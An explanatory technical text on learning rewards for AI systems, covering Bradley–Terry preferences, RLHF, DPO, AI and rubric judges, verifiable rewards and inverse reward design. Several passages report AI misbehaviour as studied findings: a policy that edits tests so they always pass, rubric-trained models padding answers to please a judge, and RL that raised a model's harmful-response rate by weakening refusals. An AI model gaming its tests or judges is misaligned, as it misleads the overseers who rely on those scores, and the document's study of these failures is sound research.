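$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

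Zeng and colleagues derive this from a person who perceives each option's reward with a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula is exact. Developers then choose the reward model that makes the recorded judgements most probable, by minimising

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{\text{better}}) - r(x_i,y_i^{\text{worse}})\big)$$

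Pairs that the model ranks wrongly add far more to the loss than pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which add almost nothing.

The recorded walks determined only the difference between the walker's two weights, w_g − w_t ≈ 2.2, because the real map offers only one trade: an extra minute of walking for a minute on grass. A designer who can ask questions can go beyond the real map. Suppose the pavement took five minutes instead of three. Would the walker still prefer it to the two-minute shortcut across the lawn? Over many mornings, the walker says yes 55% of the time. There are now two equations:

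$$w_g - w_t = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.2$$

$$w_g - 3w_t = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2$$

Subtracting one from the other gives w_t ≈ 1, and so w_g ≈ 3.2. This rules out the solutions in which the walker enjoys a longer walk, and predicts that they will take the new footbridge on 60% of mornings. It assumes that people answer questions about imaginary routes using the same reward that guides their choice of real ones.

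### Training a policy without letting it wander

In the third step, developers could simply look for the policy with the highest expected reward. But a reward model is reliable only for outcomes like those it learned from, so they usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which for a language model is normally the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

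The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

To see how strongly the penalty can act, take as a reference a clone of the walker that chooses the pavement with probability 89%, the shortcut with 10% and the unfamiliar bridge with 1%. Under the weights just found, the bridge has the highest reward. With β = 1, the best policy nevertheless takes it only 1.8% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so 62% of the time, and with β = 0.05 almost always. If the reference had given the bridge a probability of exactly zero, no value of β would lead the policy across it. A low β is therefore good if the reward model is right and risky if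 it is wrong. (A later section deals with what happens when a policy pushes a flawed reward too far.)

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested RLHF without a reference policy on simulated robots and Atari games. Raters compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. The reward model scored every step and was trained so that the two clips' total scores predicted the rater's choice, so it learned a reward for single steps from judgements of whole clips.

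Raters labelled clips while the reward model and the agent were training. In a separate test, a program replaced the raters and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. When it labelled only behaviour from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies repeated endlessly.

| Task | Human labels | Result |
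|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, and better than the true reward on some |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Learned, with some confusion when the background changed |

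Raters saw less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing.

Human judgement sometimes worked better than the official score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely earns points. The raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from. However, the researchers supplied the labels for the last three rows of the table and for two of the robot tasks, and each result with human labels comes from a single run. These experiments show that the method can work with few labels, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many a new task would need.

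When a program did the rating, comparisons also worked better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions. The training had three stages:

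1. About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between 4 and 9 of the model's answers. A ranking of 9 answers contains 36 comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to these, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The model then practised on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using PPO (the reinforcement learning method from the Minecraft experiments) to maximise reward minus the KL penalty.

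The comparisons within one ranking are closely related, so the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them together with comparisons from other rankings. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together in training solved this. Reinforcement learning made the language model worse at some standard language tests. Mixing in some of the original text-prediction training recovered most of the lost performance, whereas a larger KL penalty did not.

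Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Comparing InstructGPT with the model after stage 1 alone is more useful for weighing judgements against demonstrations. Demonstrations had already improved that model, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT in about 73% of comparisons, so judgements brought a considerable further improvement. Stage 3 took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

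These figures come from judgements by the same kind of people whose preferences the model learned. To check whether the model had overfitted to individual contractors, Ouyang and colleagues hired others who had supplied no training data, and their preferences were similar. A reward model trained on judgements from four-fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 70% accuracy, compared with 72% for the contractors it was trained on.

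The instructions given to raters can affect how the trained model answers. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility.

### DPO: the same target without a separate reward model

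RLHF of this kind is awkward to run because the reward model and the policy are both large networks, and the policy has to generate fresh answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to remove the reward model algebraically. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the same penalised objective.

**Solve for the policy.** The best policy for a given reward is the weighted Boltzmann rule that already appeared in IRL for language models:

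$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers. To see why this policy is best, use the formula to replace r in the objective, which then becomes

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_r. This formula is of little direct use because it requires a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute.

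**Invert it.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

**Substitute it into the comparison loss.** Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same term β ln Z(x), so it cancels, and what remains is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_i^{\text{better}} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{\text{better}} \mid x_i)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_i^{\text{worse}} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{\text{worse}} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

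DPO trains the policy directly with a supervised loss. Each training step makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable, with most weight on pairs where the reward encoded in the policy is higher for the worse answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Suppose the walker's reference policy uses each route half the time, β = 1, and the training data is the original pair, in which the pavement wins 90% of comparisons. The loss is lowest when the trained policy takes the pavement 90% of the time. The rewards this policy encodes are ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.6 for the pavement and ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.6 for the shortcut. The gap is 2.2, the same as for a separate reward model. With β = 0.5 the gap is still 2.2, but the policy has to take the pavement 99% of the time to encode it.

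Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, writing rewards this way does not restrict which judgements or best policies DPO can represent. Two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same judgements and have the same best policy, and every family of such rewards includes one that DPO can represent. They therefore argue that DPO has the same objective as RLHF, but uses one fewer network and needs no sampling during training.

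The experiments in the DPO paper used models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one, the task was to write positive film reviews, and a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. The two methods have the same optimum, so PPO must have ended up further from it. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO won 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 57%, with GPT-4 as the judge. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat this stand-in. These results are good evidence that DPO was easier to get working in 2023. The two methods are only guaranteed to reach the same result with ideal training and unlimited data, so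 trained networks can still differ on new inputs, as a later section discusses.

### AI judges and written verdicts

People have played a smaller part in RLHF since InstructGPT. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI and similar methods, a language model makes some of the comparisons, and people supply only written principles or a rubric for them. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) defines reward models as models that convert "human or AI preference signals" into rewards.

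Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements of summaries with people's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them only 47% of the time when asked which summary was better, and 54% when the question also mentioned concision. Yet on individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people 67–70% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (65%). GPT-4 consistently favoured longer, more repetitive summaries, which was enough to reverse the overall result. Training on an AI judge's preferences can therefore move a policy in a direction people don't want, even if the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

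Reward models have changed too. *RRC* (2026) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output a score as InstructGPT's did, from generative ones, which output their judgement as text. A generative model can reason about an answer before judging it, and recent studies found that this improves its judgements.

A better judge does not always produce a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares generative reward models with and without special training as judges, using Elo ratings (the system used for chess players) of the 4-billion-parameter policies trained with them. When the judges answered directly, the trained judge's policy peaked at 961 and the untrained judge's at 476. When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the untrained judge's policy stood at 542. In a separate test, the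 judge with the highest accuracy on fixed comparisons did not produce the best policy.

### One reward for many raters

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single reward behind all the judgements. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences to use and considered one agent with one user. Many people shaped InstructGPT, however, and Ouyang and colleagues list the groups: contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia; the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions; and the customers whose prompts the researchers used, who came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

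The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. We would see this rate if they all shared one reward and each picked the favoured answer 84% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes and 16% of them preferred the other answer. Bradley–Terry treats the second case as if it were the first. Most comparisons had only one rater, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda score, the average share of comparisons that an option wins. This assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to be compared. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the lowest loss, the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals the actual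 rate, which is the option's Borda score. The predicted rate rises with the option's reward, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Suppose 60% of raters are in a hurry and don't mind grass. They rank the shortcut first, then the bridge, then the pavement. The other 40% hate grass and rank the bridge first, then the pavement, then the shortcut.

| Route | Wins against shortcut | Wins against bridge | Wins against pavement | Borda score | Fitted reward |
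|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| Shortcut | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | −0.3 |
| Pavement | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.5 |

The reward model ranks the bridge first and predicts that 42% of raters would choose the shortcut over it, when 60% do. The bridge is easy to defend as a compromise, since it takes the hurried raters half a minute longer and lets the others avoid the grass. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda tends to favour widely acceptable options over divisive ones, and that critics see this as a bias towards blandness.

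But the result depends on which options happen to be in the data:

- If raters compare only the shortcut and the bridge, the shortcut wins by 60 to 40. Comparisons count how many people prefer something, not how much they care.
- If the data includes three more routes across the same grass that raters can't tell apart from the shortcut, the bridge's score falls to 52% and each grass route gets 54%. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many such near-duplicates, because one answer can have many wordings.
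- If developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice, as Halpern and colleagues say many do, the ranking depends on how many contests each option wins. The shortcut wins both of its contests and comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where counting how many raters prefer each answer does harm. A chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and its raters come mostly from wealthier families. These raters prefer answers about something other than Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they badly need. If people could consistently give numerical ratings of each answer's value, a reward fitted to those ratings would converge on the average value, which takes the size of the loss into account.

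Raters can also gain by lying. In the three-route example, the hurried raters could get the shortcut ranked first if just over a third of them claimed to prefer the pavement to the bridge.

Other results are more reassuring. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and another that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce this in a simplified setting. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer, which can reveal where raters disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Penalising answers with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

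Collecting more pairs won't always reveal the disagreement. If half of all raters rank three answers in one order and half in the reverse order, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six possible orders are equally common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise data can't in general identify the types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. DPO doesn't solve this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO removes the separate reward model without adding any account of whose preferences count.

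### Noise, and what raters can see

Even a single rater may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who judges different pairs by different qualities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can reproduce such a cycle. The model also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button however large the difference is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Applying this assumption to the walker changes the weights from 1 and 3.2 to about 1.3 and 4.1. The ratio barely changes, so the walker's priorities seem the same, but the larger weights make the walker seem more decisive.

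A wrong model of the judge can do more damage than that. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past a fragile object. Its risk estimates were accurate to within 2.4 percentage points. They then trained it further on comparisons from a truthful judge, which picked whichever of two descriptions was closer to what had happened. The loss matched DPO's with β = 1 and a constant reference.

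This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any simulated variation of the same push. The judge's comparisons were all accurate, and the error came entirely from treating "closer to what happened" as "more probable". An outcome that never occurs can still win a comparison by being closer to what happened than its rival. More comparisons did not help, but a loss that accounted for the judge's actual rule learned from the same data with almost no such shift. This is one simulated task, and the effect on the robot's decisions was modest.

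Finally, raters can only reward what they can see. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors didn't know where a customer would use an answer, and had to guess from the prompt what the customer wanted. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of the Atari game Q*bert, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. The researchers also had to change the robot tasks before they could use human raters. The standard rewards penalise large torques in the robot's joints, which a program can read from the simulator but a rater can't see in a video, so they removed the penalty.

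## Writing the reward down: programmed and verifiable rewards

A program can measure the torque in a robot's joints exactly and with almost no effort, while a human rater can't see it. For some tasks, a program can also measure success itself, by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of human judgements.

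Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, describe RLVR as RLHF with a different source of reward. The policy π still learns to write high-scoring answers y to prompts x, but the score is now a program's verdict v:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\,[v(x,y)], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes the check}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

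Each verdict takes very few resources to produce. Developers need neither a model of how people choose between answers nor a reward model, which could make mistakes. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain that JetBrains, which makes programming tools, chose RLVR over RLHF because a reward model's noise could have dominated the signal from which their policy learned.

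However, somebody has to write the check, and passing it has to mean that the task was done. Even comparing an answer with a known solution takes some care. The checker in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) ignores differences in formatting, so a right answer in an unexpected notation still counts. Most tasks have no reliable check, and *ARES* (2026) notes that large-scale reinforcement learning is therefore concentrated where correctness is easy to verify.

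### One coding task, from prompt to update

Mellum 2 is a 12-billion-parameter language model for software engineering. JetBrains used its own coding tasks in the model's reinforcement learning. These tasks cover twelve programming languages, and each has a test suite. The reward is the fraction of tests that the model's code passes.

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The suite has four tests: a sorted list, an unsorted list, a list of even length and an empty list. Kojic and colleagues sample 16 answers to each prompt, but four are enough to show the method:

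| Answer | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles every case | 4 of 4 | 1 | +0.67 |
| Crashes on an empty list | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| Returns whatever is in the middle, without sorting | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Doesn't run | 0 of 4 | 0 | −0.67 |

The advantage is an answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. With G answers,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

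The training step then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To keep the step small, raising a token's probability by more than 28% or lowering it by more than 20% does not improve the loss any further.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the method can't locate a mistake, and code that crashes on an empty list gets some credit for its bug. The method still works because, over many samples, answers that handle the empty list average higher scores than answers that don't. Each training step covers 256 prompts, and the version of Mellum 2 that answers without a separate reasoning trace trained for 500 steps. This produced about two million scored answers, far more than JetBrains could have paid people to read.

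The method learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. With a pass-or-fail reward and a model that succeeds 1% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups of 16 answers. Giving partial credit for each test passed makes identical scores less common. Kojic and colleagues also generate about one and a half times as many answers as they need, so they can discard the groups with identical scores.

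They leave out RLHF's KL penalty, as other large open projects do. The penalty may matter less here, partly because a test suite, unlike a reward model, works the same way on unfamiliar code as on familiar code.

### What the tests leave out

Reinforcement learning improved this version of Mellum 2 on tasks similar to those with automatic checks. Its score rose from 43% to 66% on a test of multi-step tool use, and from 30% to 42% on competition mathematics problems. But its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also rose, from 8% to 23%. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data had included examples of refusals, but safety was not among the six areas covered by reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning weakened refusals because they were no longer rewarded, though this evidence comes from a single model.

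Kojic and colleagues did notice and correct another omission. In an early run, the model that was supposed to answer briefly began writing out its reasoning, filling its mathematics answers with "wait" and similar words. The answers were often correct, so the checker accepted them. The researchers added a penalty for correct answers that contained many such words. Near the end of training, answers contained an average of 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 without the penalty. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, being able to verify an answer doesn't settle what to reward or by how much, since developers may also care about style, consistency and length.

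### Inverse reward design: a formula as evidence

Patching a reward after each surprise requires someone to notice the surprise. The alternative is to treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's goal, as in reward-rational choice. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) shows how a machine could do this.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so her formula rewards a quick arrival and penalises grass. It omits lava because she never thought of it. The robot then encounters lava between itself and the target. If it follows her formula literally, it may drive straight through.

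Inverse reward design starts from a model of Alice. Let w* be the true reward weights, w̃ the weights she wrote down, and φ̃ the average feature totals (time taken, cells of grass and so on) that a robot following w̃ would collect on her training map. Alice probably chooses weights that lead to good behaviour *on that map*:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi})$$

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with β for how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot applies Bayes' rule to work backwards from her formula to w*:

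1. The training map has no lava. Whatever formula Alice writes, the robot's lava total on that map is zero.
2. The true weight on lava therefore has no effect on how well any formula performs there, so Alice would have been equally likely to write this formula whether she hated lava or loved it.
3. The robot learns nothing about lava from the formula, and its belief stays at the prior. It does learn about grass, because a designer who liked grass would be unlikely to write a formula that avoids it.

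To see what the robot should do next, suppose each cell of dirt costs 1. The direct route crosses six cells of dirt and two of lava, and the detour crosses ten cells of dirt. The robot considers three rewards for a cell of lava equally likely:

| True reward per cell of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
| 0, as in Alice's formula | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| *Average* | *−6* | *−10* |

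A robot that is uncertain about the reward weights will still drive through the lava if it maximises the average reward, because averaging over the possible weights is the same as using their mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route whose worst-case reward is highest, which is the detour.

A faster approximation makes the link with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) explicit. The robot computes how it would behave on the training map under Alice's formula, then runs maximum-entropy IRL as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The better Alice is assumed to be at writing rewards, the larger β is. The robot thus treats an explicit specification as implicit evidence, with the same strengths and weaknesses as a recorded walk.

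In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava substantially less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each cell. All the methods did worse when the formula relied on a classifier's labels, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. No real designers took part, and the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure.

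A robot that plans for the worst case will avoid unfamiliar lava, but it will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer follow-up questions, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops into a method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about one true reward. In its experiments, this was less work for designers and gave better results.

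A test suite could be read in the same way. The four median tests are good evidence about short lists of numbers and say almost nothing about lists with missing values. RLVR takes the tests literally, however. Under a literal reading, a policy that can edit the tests so that they always pass, an example from *Reward Function Design*, earns full marks. (A later section deals with how policies exploit written rewards.)

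### Rubrics: written criteria, learned judgement

No program can check an essay outline or a letter of apology, and training on mathematics doesn't make up for this. Bhaskar and colleagues compared models trained mainly to reason about mathematics with similar models trained to reason about everyday requests, using a reward model trained on human preferences to score the second group's answers during training. The mathematics models did 10 to 25 points worse on chat and creative writing.

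Another option is to reward reasoning for making a known good answer more probable, which requires an example answer but no checker. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found that using the logarithm of that probability as the reward worked about as well as pass-or-fail rewards on mathematics, or better. On long answers with no checker, this reward only matched SFT, and the models largely stopped reasoning before they answered, so the method had in effect turned back into imitation.

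Rubrics keep the idea of a written reward but let a language model do the checking. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, each with a weight. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish it from a constitution, which lists general principles for all prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which the judge decides whether each criterion k holds (g_k = 1) or not (g_k = 0), and undesirable properties have negative weights:

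$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for an apology to a neighbour for trampling their flowerbed. The rubric gives 5 points for admitting the damage, 3 for offering to replace the plants, and −4 for blaming the neighbour. A letter that admits the damage and does not blame the neighbour, but offers nothing, scores (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. A blank page scores 4/12 = 0.33 because it does not blame the neighbour. This does no harm when training compares answers to the same prompt, since the same 0.33 is added to every answer's score.

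People can read and edit a rubric, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters. But a trained model still has to judge whether a letter "admits the damage". *Autorubric* (2026) describes such rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. They can be very cheap. In the paper's small demonstration, with about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt, the judge cost about $12 for the whole training run.

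A language model often writes the rubric as well. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model turns a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The reward is still written down, but people contribute only the reference answer.

Rubrics are as prone to omissions as any other written reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric training made a model's answers to research questions more complete but less focused. A judge model preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. But at most 1% of those answers met the judge's standard for avoiding padding and repetition, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers.

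### How developers combine the methods

Two technical reports from 2026 show that developers use rubrics and programmed checks alongside the other methods. One of them, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Stage | Mellum 2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: imitation of existing text | About 10.6 trillion tokens | 32–33 trillion tokens |
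| SFT: imitation of chosen answers | Chat, code, tool use, reasoning, refusals | Separately for specialist models in different domains |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Tests, answer matching, other programs | Rules and test cases |
| Reinforcement learning on other tasks | A language model judges some free-form answers | A language model judges answers with rubrics |
| Final step | None; JetBrains releases two separate models | One model learns from the specialists |

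Kojic and colleagues say that every prompt in their training data has an unambiguous programmatic check. But one of their verifiers is a judge model, so it seems that the claim is slightly exaggerated and that even a pipeline designed around programmatic checks needs some judgement.

DeepSeek's researchers dropped conventional reward models, which output only a score, because training them requires extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. The researchers report that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, and that the policy's reasoning ability makes its scoring highly robust. But a policy that judges its own answers is probably prone to the same errors in both roles, so the claim of robustness needs independent testing.

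The final step is on-policy distillation, in which one model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. This is close to DAgger, with the specialists as the expert who labels the learner's own mistakes. DeepSeek-V4's training therefore starts with imitating people's writing and ends with imitating models that reinforcement learning has improved.

According to *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on another open model, the middle stages have different roles. SFT establishes how the model responds, and reinforcement learning brings the gains in areas such as mathematics and code. Mixing rewards also seems to help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better together than either did alone.

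The largest American laboratories generally publish much less about their training. The reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release with new models mainly cover capabilities and risks. They usually omit how the rubrics are worded and weighted, how accurate the judges are, and how much of the training relies on human comparisons, AI judgements and programmed checks. Detailed accounts of how the methods are combined therefore come mostly from developers who release their models' weights, and the most widely used chatbots may be trained with a different mixture.

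## Can a reward be recovered from what people do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and assistance games both infer a person's goal from their behaviour. The recorded walks already gave reason to doubt that this is possible, because every pair of weights with w_g − w_t = 2.2 reproduces the walker's 90% exactly. Recording more mornings would give a more precise estimate of this difference, but would not determine either weight.

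This causes no trouble until the routes change. Suppose roadworks lengthen the pavement route from three minutes to five, while the route over the lawn stays the same. The pavement's reward now exceeds the shortcut's by w_g − 3w_t, which is 2.2 − 2w_t. Weights of w_t = 0.5 and w_t = 2 both fit the old data perfectly, but the walker should now take the pavement on 77% of mornings under the first and 14% under the second.

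In this example, the machine is given the rule the walker uses to turn rewards into choices. For real people, that rule is unknown too, which is the harder problem.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Any constant reward, including zero, fits whatever the person does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another trivial solution, which rewards the action the person takes in each state and gives zero for all the others. Neither reward helps on a new map.

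Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is less obvious. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with Φ = 0 where the task ends. Then change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The optimal policies stay the same. The proof takes two lines:

1. Along any trajectory from s₀, the added terms sum to $\sum_h \gamma^h\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$, because each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus.
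2. Every policy's expected return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

For example, suppose a bench on the pavement has a potential of 10 and γ is 1. The new reward gives the walker 10 points for reaching the bench and takes 10 away for leaving it. No one could use records of the walks to distinguish this walker from one who is indifferent to the bench.

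Cao and colleagues show that for one common kind of noisy chooser, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. Their demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to Boltzmann choices with temperature T. For any function v of the states, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

$$R(s,a) = T\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

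The last two terms are a shaping term with Φ = −v. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the reward still has 10 free numbers. Cao and colleagues see this ambiguity as the basic difficulty of IRL. Behaviour reveals how good an action is overall, but not how much of that value is immediate reward and how much comes from the states that follow.

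The two-line proof doesn't depend on the map, so shaping is harmless on any map as long as the learner takes the same potentials to it. A learner that describes the reward by weights takes the weights instead, which is why the roadworks cause trouble. On the old map, adding the same amount c to both of the walker's weights lowers the reward of each route by 3c, which is a case of shaping. After the roadworks, the same change lowers the reward of the pavement by 5c and that of the shortcut by 3c, so it is no longer shaping.

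### What demonstrations and comparisons can determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how precisely each kind of evidence can determine a reward. They assume unlimited data and a correct model of the human, so any remaining ambiguity comes from the evidence itself. They then check whether that ambiguity matters for a given use, which it doesn't if all the rewards that fit the evidence would lead to the same result.

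| Evidence, in unlimited quantity | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| The behaviour of a perfect optimiser | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and the rewards of steps that nobody can reach |
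| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

*"Noisy" means that raters follow the Boltzmann rule with a known temperature.*

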